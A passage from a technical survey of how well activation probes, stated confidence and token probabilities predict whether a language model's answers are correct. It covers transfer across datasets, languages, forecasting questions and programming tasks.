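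This score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones. In 81 of the 100 pairs, the right answer belongs to the first question and the wrong one to the second, so the score orders them correctly. In 18 pairs, both answers belong to the same question and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds nine. The score orders the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, but the within-question AUROC is 0.5 because the score can't distinguish between answers to the same question.

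The real probe is closer to this example than its overall AUROC suggests, because it mainly detects which questions the model can answer and only weakly detects which of the sampled answers is right. Its within-question AUROC is 0.650 with Qwen and 0.637 with Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer occurs among the samples.

Xi and colleagues confirmed this by sampling 32 responses per question and keeping the one the probe scored highest. With Qwen on TriviaQA, this gave 77.8% correct, against 77.1% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 32 responses was correct for 87.9% of the questions, so for about 10% of questions the probe gave a wrong answer the highest score when a correct one was available. On NQ-open, choosing by probe score did worse than taking the most common answer, at 45.8% against 49.2%.

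Probes can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. In a separate experiment on MMLU, the researchers asked Qwen each question with its options in four different orders. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time, a probe trained on MMLU still scored that answer at 0.67. Such a probe can indicate that the model seems to know a subject, but this is of little help when what the model has learned is false.

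### Training the model to state the probe's number

Xi and colleagues use the probe to prepare training data, so that users who see only text can benefit from its signal. They sample 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, score every response with the probe, and replace the model's stated confidence with the probe's score. In the York case, 85 becomes 66, both in the chain of thought and after the answer. A second language model filters out responses whose wording doesn't fit the new number, such as "definitely true" followed by 35. The researchers then finetune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses, so that it states its confidence without a probe.

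Finetuning Qwen on responses whose confidence numbers have been replaced with probe scores lowers the average ECE of its stated confidence on the three unfamiliar datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. Using the average probe score for all responses to a question lowers it further, to 0.099, as expected if the useful information concerns the question. Finetuning on responses with their original confidence numbers leaves ECE at 0.522, so the new numbers account for almost all of the improvement. The frozen probe is still better calibrated than the finetuned model, with an average ECE of 0.062.

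A more direct label is the share of a question's sampled answers that were right. It estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe does, but the model trained on it had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model learns the probe's scores more easily because they draw on information already in its activations, while some of the variation in measured accuracy can only be memorized question by question.

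Good results are possible without a probe, however. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence number directly against right and wrong answers, reached an out-of-domain ECE of 0.125. It had a better AUROC (0.815 against 0.783) and Brier score (0.136 against 0.147) than the model trained on individual probe scores.

### Predicting the success rate itself

If a probe mostly detects which questions a model can answer, the model's chance of success on a question may be the more natural target. Yang, Wu and colleagues used this target in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (February 2026) and called it capability calibration. The target μ(x) is the model's expected accuracy on a question x over repeated samples, the same quantity as p_question in *CALIBER*.

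They estimated μ from 100 sampled answers per question and measured each score s by its mean squared distance from μ:

capability Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (s_i − μ_i)².

This differs from the ordinary Brier score by the randomness of the answers themselves:

expected ordinary Brier = capability Brier + (1/N) · Σ_i μ_i · (1 − μ_i).

Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 70% of samples, and a method estimates its chance of being correct at 0.7. The capability loss is zero, but the ordinary Brier score still averages 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21, and no estimate fixed before the model answers can do better. Capability loss leaves out this unavoidable part, so its values are lower than ordinary Brier scores and not comparable with them.

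All the scores discussed here, trained and untrained, are based on the question alone. For stated confidence, the model is prompted to reason about its uncertainty and then say how likely it is to answer correctly. The linear probe uses the activations at the last token of the question, averaged across all layers. The three models are Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and gpt-oss-20b.

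The table compares raw stated confidence with a probe trained on TriviaQA. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and the table covers 90 of its problems.

| Capability Brier (lower is better) | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo: accuracy | 2% | 93% | 90% | 47% |
| Olmo: stated confidence | 0.274 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.213 |
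| Olmo: probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Olmo: probe trained on matching data | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.109 |
| Qwen: accuracy | 3% | 94% | 83% | 21% |
| Qwen: stated confidence | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.098 | 0.409 |
| Qwen: probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.108 |
| Qwen: probe trained on matching data | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss: accuracy | 4% | 96% | 96% | 69% |
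| gpt-oss: stated confidence | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss: probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| gpt-oss: probe trained on matching data | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.097 |

The trivia probe beats stated confidence on SimpleQA with all three models and loses to it on GSM8K and MATH-500 with all three. On AIME, the probe beats stated confidence by a wide margin with the two models that get most of the problems wrong, so mathematics alone does not explain the losses. The models are nearly always right on GSM8K and MATH-500, which favours high stated confidence, as RewardBench did with the judges.

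How well the probes transfer to mathematics also varies greatly between models. Qwen answers 60% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly. Giving every GSM8K answer a score of 0.60 would produce a loss of at most 0.17, so Qwen's probe, with a loss of 0.241, does worse than a score that is the same for every answer. For gpt-oss, the corresponding constant is 0.65 and would have a loss of at least 0.094, while the probe's loss is only 0.027.

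Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well between datasets in one domain but inconsistently between domains. Their table shows a large exception within one domain, between two datasets of factual questions. Probes trained on SimpleQA, where the models are almost always wrong, scored 0.33 to 0.57 on TriviaQA (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.26 to 0.29 expected from random numbers. Transfer from TriviaQA to SimpleQA worked with every model. Probes trained on GSM8K, where the models are usually right, scored 0.52 to 0.86 on SimpleQA, presumably because they rated nearly every answer as likely to be correct. A training set with plenty of both right and wrong answers may matter as much as a similar subject.

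Training on a mix of subjects helped on some tests but not others. For Olmo, adding GSM8K to the TriviaQA training data cut the loss on MATH-500 from 0.155 to 0.055 and barely changed the result on TriviaQA. On MMLU, which covers many other subjects, the mixed probe did slightly worse than either probe trained on a single dataset.

### Stated confidence after recalibration

Yang and colleagues also recalibrated stated confidence by fitting isotonic regression on the same training questions as the matching probe. They compared the two methods on three models and seven datasets (the five above, plus MMLU and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions). The probe had the lower loss in 12 of the 21 comparisons and recalibrated confidence had the lower loss in eight, with one tie.

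Which method does better depends on the model. The probe did better on all seven datasets with Olmo and on five with Qwen. With gpt-oss, recalibrated confidence did better on six and tied with the probe on MATH-500. Its loss was 0.081 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.103 for the probe, and 0.055 on AIME, compared with 0.097. This may be because gpt-oss reasons before it states its confidence, so it may work through part of the problem, while the probe uses activations from before the model has written anything. Stated confidence also takes more compute, because the model has to generate text to produce it.

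These maps were fitted on labelled examples from the dataset being tested, so the result applies to familiar data. Xi and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to unfamiliar data. They fitted a map only on TriviaQA, and it performed much worse than the probe. If a developer has marked answers from the new task, it is reasonable to try recalibrating stated confidence first, particularly with a model like gpt-oss, but a map fitted on another task is much less useful.

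### Probes that read only the question

Older results are similar for facts but worse for mathematics. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now well behind the best systems. Its probe reads the last token of the question and is a version of the mass-mean probe that Liu and colleagues used.

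The score isn't a probability, so the study measures only ranking. The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA. They compared it with stated confidence and with a classifier whose only input is a general-purpose embedding of the question's text, much like the classifiers Kapoor and colleagues tried. The table gives averages over the six models.

| AUROC | Probe | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
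|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The text classifier does best on TriviaQA, which supports the suspicion that a probe's in-domain success comes partly from recognizing hard questions. It loses most of its advantage on other data, while the probe holds up on birth years and does even better on cities. The activations therefore contain information about which questions this model can answer, beyond what is in the wording of the questions. Training the probe on 2,560 questions gave about the same performance as training it on the full 48,540.

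Stated confidence performed poorly overall. For several models its AUROC was 0.50 or very close to it, which is what a model would score if it stated the same number almost every time. The probe did better on average, but not in every case. On simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.913, above the probe's 0.835, and on Olympic medals the text classifier beat the probe with Qwen 2.5 7B.

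On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601, and more TriviaQA training data didn't help. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations carry a signal about success on these problems, but the direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers may involve different signals. The same trivia probe did well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the subject alone can't explain the poor results on GSM8K. A model can answer such sums from memory or in a single step, while a GSM8K problem takes several steps.

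The probe's scores also reflected something like doubt. Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt didn't offer this option, and the probe's scores were lower on those questions than on questions the models answered wrongly.

### Agreement on facts, disagreement on mathematics

Across the three studies, probes trained on TriviaQA beat raw stated confidence on every other set of short factual questions, with all eleven models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured ranking, Yang and colleagues measured distance from the true success rate, and Xi and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration. The agreement is strong because the studies used different models, probes and reading positions, but only Xi and colleagues also tested recalibrated stated confidence on unfamiliar facts.

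None of the studies found that a probe trained on trivia works as well on mathematics, but they disagree about what goes wrong. Xi and colleagues' probe could still rank correct answers above incorrect ones on MATH-500, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe almost entirely lost this ability on GSM8K. The point at which each probe reads the activations could explain the difference. Xi and colleagues' probe reads them after the model has worked through the problem, when they may reflect errors in the calculation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe reads them at the question, so it has to predict whether the model will succeed. The older models in the GSM8K experiment also solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, so they may have answered without writing out their working. Training both kinds of probe on the same trivia responses and testing them on the same mathematics solutions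 would separate the effect of the reading position from the differences in models and problems.

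## One probe across six languages

When a probe trained on trivia is tested on mathematics, the topic, difficulty and answer length all change. Translated question sets make a cleaner test because the questions stay the same while the language changes. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) used two such sets to test whether a probe trained on a model's French answers still works in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese.

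### The same questions, six times

MKQA consists of human translations of questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. Kyriakou and colleagues kept 5,237 questions per language, leaving out yes/no questions and those whose answers change over time. They also used 4,215 questions from Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, keeping only those that make sense without their multiple-choice options. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with Qwen's reasoning mode off, and let both models answer in a few words.

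Qwen's accuracy on MKQA still varies by language, with 18% of questions right in French, 26% in English and 12% in Japanese. On Global-MMLU the grader also varies. GPT-4.1 marked the French answers and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini marked the rest. The two graders agreed on 94.4% of a set of French answers, so the change of grader probably has a small effect, but MKQA is the cleaner test.

Training the probe on French allows tests on a closely related language, Spanish, and on a more distant one, English, which dominates most models' training data.

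### A weighted average of layers

Most of the probes described so far read one layer, or average several layers equally. This one learns how much weight to give each layer:

α_l = exp(u_l) / Σ_k exp(u_k), h̄ = Σ_l α_l · h_l, p = σ(v·h̄ + b),

where h_l is the activation vector at layer l and u_l is a learned number. The exponentials make the layer weights α_l positive, and dividing by their total makes them add up to 1. The last step is an ordinary linear probe on the averaged vector. Kyriakou and colleagues trained one version on the last token of the answer and another on the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. They repeated the training ten times and applied the French probe to the other languages without any adjustment.

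One detail of the training affects calibration. Because most answers are wrong, the loss function gives extra weight to the right ones, in proportion to the ratio of wrong to right answers. For Qwen's French MKQA answers this weight, w₊, is about 4.6. A probe that minimized such a loss perfectly would give an answer with a true chance p of being right the score

s = w₊p / (w₊p + 1 − p).

An answer with an 18% chance of being correct would get a score of 0.5. The order of the answers stays the same, but the scores are too high even in French.

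### From French to five other languages

These are the results for Qwen on MKQA at the last answer token. The same-language columns show results for a probe trained on the language being tested.

| Test language | Answers correct | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, same-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, same-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
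| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The French probe ranks Spanish and Russian answers about as well as probes trained on those languages, even though Russian uses another alphabet. Its worst results are on Japanese, although that is the language where training a probe on the same language works best. So the activations contain a strong signal about Japanese answers, but the direction learned from French misses much of it.

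Grading errors are an unlikely cause. In a small check against native speakers, the grader marked only 62% of the correct Japanese answers as correct, the lowest share of any language, but the same-language probe still reached 0.87 with grades from the same source.

The languages rank differently on calibration than on AUROC. Japanese has the worst AUROC but ties with Russian for the lowest ECE of any language except French. Spanish has a higher ECE despite its excellent AUROC.

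### The winner depends on the measure

Kyriakou and colleagues compared the French probe with three scores that need no training, and with a mass-mean probe. For sequence probability they used the length-normalized form, and they asked for stated confidence in the language of the question. These are again the results for Qwen on MKQA:

| Method | Spanish AUROC | Spanish ECE | Russian AUROC | Russian ECE | Japanese AUROC | Japanese ECE |
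|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French probe | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Mass-mean probe | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Sequence probability | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Sequence probability ranks Spanish and Russian answers about as well as the probe does, and ranks Japanese answers much better, but its values are far too high to use as probabilities. The paper describes stated confidence as the worst calibrated method, which is true on average, but sequence probability is slightly worse calibrated in Spanish and Russian.

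The probe's lead in ranking follows the same pattern as in the ProbeDrift experiments. Averaged over both models and both question sets, its AUROC in French is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for sequence probability. In the other five languages, the probe averages 0.75, compared with 0.77 for sequence probability, which ranks better in 12 of the 20 combinations of model, question set and language. The probe is still better calibrated, with a lower ECE in 18 of the 20.

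Token probabilities do much better here than in Xi and colleagues' experiment, where they ranked worst. Qwen answers without reasoning first, so the result fits the earlier suggestion that a chain of thought makes token probabilities less reliable. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanation.

P(True) has the lowest ECE in all three languages, but it looks well calibrated only because Qwen is usually wrong. Its ECE and Brier score on MKQA are identical to two decimals in every language, and both are within 0.01 of Qwen's accuracy. A score of zero for every answer would make both equal to the accuracy. The prompt may explain this. It asks for "(A)" or "(B)", but the paper describes the score as the probability of the token "true", which a model following the instruction is unlikely to produce.

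The probe's scores aren't good probabilities either. On MKQA, giving every answer a 0.18 probability of being correct, which is Qwen's accuracy in French, yields a lower (better) Brier score than the French probe in all five new languages. In Spanish, for example, the constant gets 0.15 and the probe 0.19. Using the constant requires no labels from the new language.

### Distance and accuracy as explanations

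Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that the ranking gets worse because activations differ more between distant languages (covariate shift), and that calibration gets worse because the model's accuracy differs between languages (label shift).

To check this, they repeated the experiment for all 30 pairs of training and test languages. They report that probes rank answers best in languages that share a family branch and a script with the training language, and that calibration transfers best between languages in which the model is about equally accurate. The table shows how much worse the French and English probes do than same-language probes at the last answer token, averaged over both models and both question sets.

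| Test language | French probe: loss in AUROC | French probe: rise in ECE | Accuracy difference from French | English probe: loss in AUROC | English probe: rise in ECE | Accuracy difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Polish | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
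| Russian | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

On average, the loss in AUROC is smallest between closely related languages and largest for Japanese, which supports the first half of the explanation. Individual results are uneven. The French probe loses 0.23 on Japanese with Qwen on MKQA, but 0.07 or less in the other three cases. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a similar trend for probes that detect grammatical errors in seventeen languages. The correlation between transfer and distance was −0.66, but it weakened to −0.47 among the thirteen languages whose probes worked at all.

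The second half has much weaker support. Qwen's accuracy on MKQA is 18% in both French and Spanish, and the French probe ranks the answers equally well in both. Yet the probe's ECE rises from 0.12 in French to 0.20 in Spanish, which is 0.09 above the Spanish-trained probe's ECE. A difference in accuracy can't explain this increase, but a uniform offset in the scores could. The increase is larger for Llama. Its accuracy on MKQA is 27% in French, 24% in Spanish and 17% in Russian, but the French probe's ECE is 0.11 in French, 0.54 in Spanish and 0.11 in Russian.

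There is also a limit to how much label shift alone can do. Let π be the model's accuracy and s a score. For each bin m, let A_m be the sum of 1 − s over the right answers in that bin, divided by the number of all right answers, and B_m the sum of s over the wrong answers in that bin, divided by the number of all wrong answers. Then

ECE = Σ_m |π·A_m − (1 − π)·B_m|.

Under pure label shift, every A_m and B_m stays the same and only π changes. If π changes by d, each term changes by at most |d| · (A_m + B_m), and ECE therefore changes by at most

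|d| · Σ_m (A_m + B_m) = |d| · (1 − s̄_right + s̄_wrong),

where s̄_right and s̄_wrong are the average scores of right and wrong answers. As long as right answers score higher on average, the bracket is below 1, and ECE can't change by more than accuracy does.

The French probe exceeds this limit in 14 of its 20 tests on other languages. In ten of those, the change in ECE is larger than the change in accuracy by at least 0.05, which is too much for rounding to explain. ECE also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation as high as 0.10 for Llama in Japanese. But the largest excess, 0.40 for Llama in Spanish, is far outside that range, so something other than accuracy must have changed.

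The English probe's average rise in ECE follows the same order across languages as the accuracy differences, but that order is also expected from linguistic distance, so these averages can't separate the two causes. Most of the pattern also comes from Llama on MKQA. Across the English probe's 20 tests, the rise in ECE and the accuracy difference have a correlation of 0.53, but without the five tests of Llama on MKQA it is about −0.15. For the French probe's 20 tests, the correlation is 0.05.

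Probes that read the end of the prompt give further evidence that accuracy isn't the main cause. They judge the same questions and answers as probes that read the last answer token, so the accuracy differences are identical. Yet the prompt-end probe trained on French has an average ECE only 0.01 above that of same-language probes, compared with 0.13 at the last answer token. Most of the calibration loss must therefore come from differences between languages in the answer's activations. Prompt-end probes can still be poorly calibrated in another language, though. The one trained on English has an ECE of 0.65 on Llama's Japanese MKQA answers.

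The probe that reads the prompt also ranks answers less well. For Qwen on MKQA, its AUROC is 0.73 in French and 0.71 in Spanish, against 0.82 in both languages for the probe that reads the answer. The last answer token is therefore usually the better choice for ranking answers in a new language. The prompt is better if the scores have to serve as probabilities and no labeled answers are available.

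### Where the shared signal sits

The transfer depends largely on the middle layers. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed groups of three neighbouring layers from the trained probe, removing middle layers reduced performance most. Removing late layers sometimes improved results in new languages, perhaps because the probe had learned French-specific features from them.

The learned layer weights differ less between training languages than between training runs in the same language. They may not be needed, since a probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so the linear step can recover the useful information from a plain average.

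Middle layers also matter for confidence scores taken from the model's own output. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of over 100 languages, found that LLaMA3's confidence had an average ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Late-middle layers gave a better calibrated signal than the final layer, which produces the token probabilities. The paper attributes the gap to English-centred training, which shapes the final layer.

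### Competition mathematics in ten languages

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) also tested transfer between languages, using harder questions, in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*. They translated 3,000 competition mathematics problems from English into nine languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They used eight model configurations, sampled five solutions to each problem, and trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. They did not give right answers extra weight in the training loss.

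| Average over eight configurations and nine languages | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on English | 0.697 | 0.095 |
| Probe trained on all ten languages | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| Probe trained on the test language | 0.746 | 0.032 |

The English probe loses about 0.05 in AUROC, but its ECE is three times that of the same-language probe. Unlike Kyriakou and colleagues' prompt-reading probes, it loses much of its calibration. Larger accuracy differences may be one reason, because they leave more room for label shift, although the study doesn't isolate that effect. Qwen3-4B solves 72% of the problems in English, 50% on average in the other languages and only 15% in Swahili.

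All three probes were trained on 2,100 problems, so the ten-language probe improved because of the mixture, not extra data. But its training set included 210 problems in each test language, so its result doesn't show how well a mixture works for a language not included in it.

Recalibration helped less. Paganelli and colleagues fitted a single increasing function to the English probe's scores, using marked solutions pooled from all nine languages. For Qwen3-4B this lowered ECE only from 0.125 to 0.099, while the ten-language probe reached 0.043. One function can't correct every language well because the size of the English probe's error differs between languages, so the same score can need a large correction in one and a small correction in another.

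They also tried the scores in a router, which sends each problem to the model with the best balance of estimated success and cost. A separate probe for each candidate model uses the activations of Qwen3-4B to predict whether that model will succeed. With probes trained on English and the setting chosen for the highest success rate, the router solved 80.8% of the problems. Recalibration made the scores for different models easier to compare, and success rose to 85.0%. Always using the strongest model gave 85.9%. Only the ten-language probes did better, with 86.6% at a 13% lower estimated cost.

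## Forecasting, program code and in-context recall: where the probe keeps a lead

Three experiments from 2026 are more favourable to the probe than most earlier ones. They cover forecasts of news events, a model's verdicts on computer programs, and recall of information given in the prompt. In each, the probe still outperforms a competing score on at least some new data, though the new data are often similar to the old and the competing score is sometimes weak.

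### Forecasting the news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news articles into about 52,000 training questions, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They used these to train an 8B version of Qwen3, with a reward for both a right answer and an accurate probability. If the model states a probability q, it earns 1 + 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is

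p · (1 + 2q − q²) − (1 − p) · q² = p + p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p. Stated confidence trained this way should be harder for a probe to beat than an ordinary model's. Chandak and colleagues found that the training also improved calibration on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, none of which asks for forecasts.

In July 2026, another group of researchers used the same collection of questions to compare probes with stated confidence. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, also finetuned for forecasting. It usually receives five news articles with the question, then reasons and gives an answer with a probability. The probe uses activations from layer 21 of 36, for the tokens up to the end of the reasoning, and pools them by covariance, which captures how they vary together from token to token. The researchers also trained probes for two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI,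 GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model and test questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis 8B, main test set | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis 8B, Sky Sports | – | – | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.59 | – | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test set | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, main test set | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

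On the main test set, the two AUROCs for Eternis 8B are 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe and stated confidence rank its answers about equally well, but the probe's ECE is less than half that of stated confidence. The probe also has the lower ECE on both outside news sources. But its calibration is much worse on Al Jazeera, where its ECE of 0.140 is higher than that of stated confidence on the main test set.

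The GLM models' stated confidence is much less well calibrated than Eternis 8B's, as expected if forecasting training helps. Their probes also rank answers better, although part of that lead may come from answers the models draft while still reasoning. After the researchers excluded such cases for GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 responses remained and the lead in AUROC was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111).

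Two details make the result for Eternis 8B less certain. The 3,020 responses in the main test cover only 302 questions, with ten for each. The researchers also appear to have chosen the probe's layer, pooling and reading position by comparing options on the test questions, which favours the probe. For the GLM models, they used separate validation questions.

### Better calibration with the same ranking

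Eternis 8B is nearly calibrated when it states a probability below 0.5, but too confident above that. Answers it gives a probability of 0.93 are right 70% of the time, and those it gives 0.75 are right 44% of the time. Lowering these probabilities to 0.70 and 0.44 would correct them, but wouldn't change the AUROC because the answers would stay in the same order.

A probe learns this kind of correction during training because cross-entropy penalizes scores that don't match how often the answers are right. The outcome still depends on the probe's design. In the forecasting experiment, probes with attention pooling, which learn how much weight to give each token, ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident.

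Recalibrating stated confidence could produce the same correction without a probe. The forecasting comparison uses raw stated probabilities, so it can't show whether the activations contributed anything beyond rescaling those probabilities. A recalibration map fitted to the training questions might fail on the outside sources, as Xi and colleagues' map fitted on TriviaQA did on other factual questions.

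The researchers did include recalibrated scores in a separate test on mathematics. They trained probes on mathematics problems and tested them on 580 solutions to AIME and AMC competition problems. With an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best other score, and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. They then trained a version of the model to state better-calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked solutions better (0.929 against 0.865), but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.125 against the probe's 0.143. This pattern is the reverse of the result for Eternis 8B.

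In forecasting, most of what the probe detects is present before the model starts to reason. A probe that reads only the prompt reaches an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the chosen probe. It gives all ten responses to a question the same score, so it can only separate questions the model can answer from questions it can't. The articles in the prompt are one likely source of this signal. Eternis 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't.

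### Verdicts on programs in another language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write up to ten programs for each problem and then answer Yes or No to whether each of their own programs was correct. The researchers checked these verdicts by running tests on the programs. Their main question was whether a score can predict which verdicts are correct. This differs from predicting whether the program works, because rejecting a broken program is a correct verdict.

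In this study, "confidence" means the probability of the Yes or No token that the model produces. The probe is linear and uses the hidden state from one layer at the last token of the prompt. For the language test, Campos and colleagues used the same programming problems in Python, C++ and Java, and no problem appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the model's verdict is correct, averaged over languages.

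| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The ordinary probe loses about 0.1 with both models. With Qwen, its average lead over confidence is then only 0.025, and the probe trained on Python does worse than confidence on both C++ and Java. With gpt-oss, the lead is still 0.13, mainly because confidence is close to chance.

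### Finding the part of the activations that sets the verdict

The table's last two methods try to use only the part of the activations that determines the model's answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) introduced both for other language tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They argued that features the model uses to solve a task should remain informative when irrelevant details change, while features that merely accompany right answers may not. In one test, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, and an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.44 when the sentences were reworded. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of their ten tests on changed data.

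Campos and colleagues look for a subspace, here a set of six directions in activation space, that controls the verdict:

1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, for example one it accepted and one it rejected.
2. Run the model on the first program, but replace the activation's components along the six directions with those from the second.
3. Adjust the directions until the model regularly gives the second program's verdict.

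If R is a matrix whose six columns are these directions, the replacement is

h_new = h_first + R · Rᵀ · (h_second − h_first).

The rest of the first program's activation stays the same. The value probe takes the six numbers Rᵀh as input and learns to tell accepted programs from rejected ones. It is trained only on programs the model judged correctly. Its score is the distance of its predicted probability from one half, so a program near the boundary between Yes and No gets a low score. Counterfactual simulation instead inserts the program's six components into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce the program's verdict, which takes 16 more passes through the model.

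In a new language, Qwen's value probe beats the better of confidence and the ordinary probe by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). The small number of dimensions doesn't explain this lead, because probes on random six-dimensional subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned subspace.

The advantage doesn't carry over to gpt-oss. All three trained methods lose 0.07 to 0.12 there, and neither causal method is significantly ahead of the best alternative. The value probe loses least but starts from the lowest score. In some of gpt-oss's layers, replacing the six components changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. A value probe on those layers still did no better than one on a random subspace, so a direction can control the model's answer without indicating whether it is right.

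For Qwen, the causal methods gain mostly by identifying problems on which the model's judgments are unreliable. In comparisons limited to programs for the same problem, all the trained methods have an AUROC of about 0.62 in a new language.

### A different benchmark, and a different target

Campos and colleagues also varied the problems, which the language test keeps the same. They trained on LiveCodeBench, which contains competition problems, and tested on BigCodeBench, whose practical tasks call software libraries, and then did the reverse. The ordinary probe scored between 0.48 and 0.52 in all four tests of verdicts, and confidence scored higher each time, between 0.54 and 0.67. Part of the difficulty lies in BigCodeBench itself, where even a probe trained on matching data reached only 0.64 with Qwen and 0.51 with gpt-oss. With Qwen, the causal methods did no better than the ordinary probe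 when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, but in the other direction they reached 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.67 for confidence.

When the probe predicts whether the program works, it is compared with the probability of Yes, a form of P(True), which is a stronger baseline.

| AUROC for working programs | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: probability of Yes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
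| Qwen: probe | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss: probability of Yes | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss: probe | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The probe's large lead in the same language shrinks to a statistically insignificant 0.035 with Qwen and disappears with gpt-oss. The comparison may even favor the gpt-oss probe, because the researchers made this reasoning model answer without reasoning. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason raised the AUROC of the probability of Yes from 0.68 to 0.73 and used about 1,100 tokens per program.

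### Recalling a pairing from the prompt

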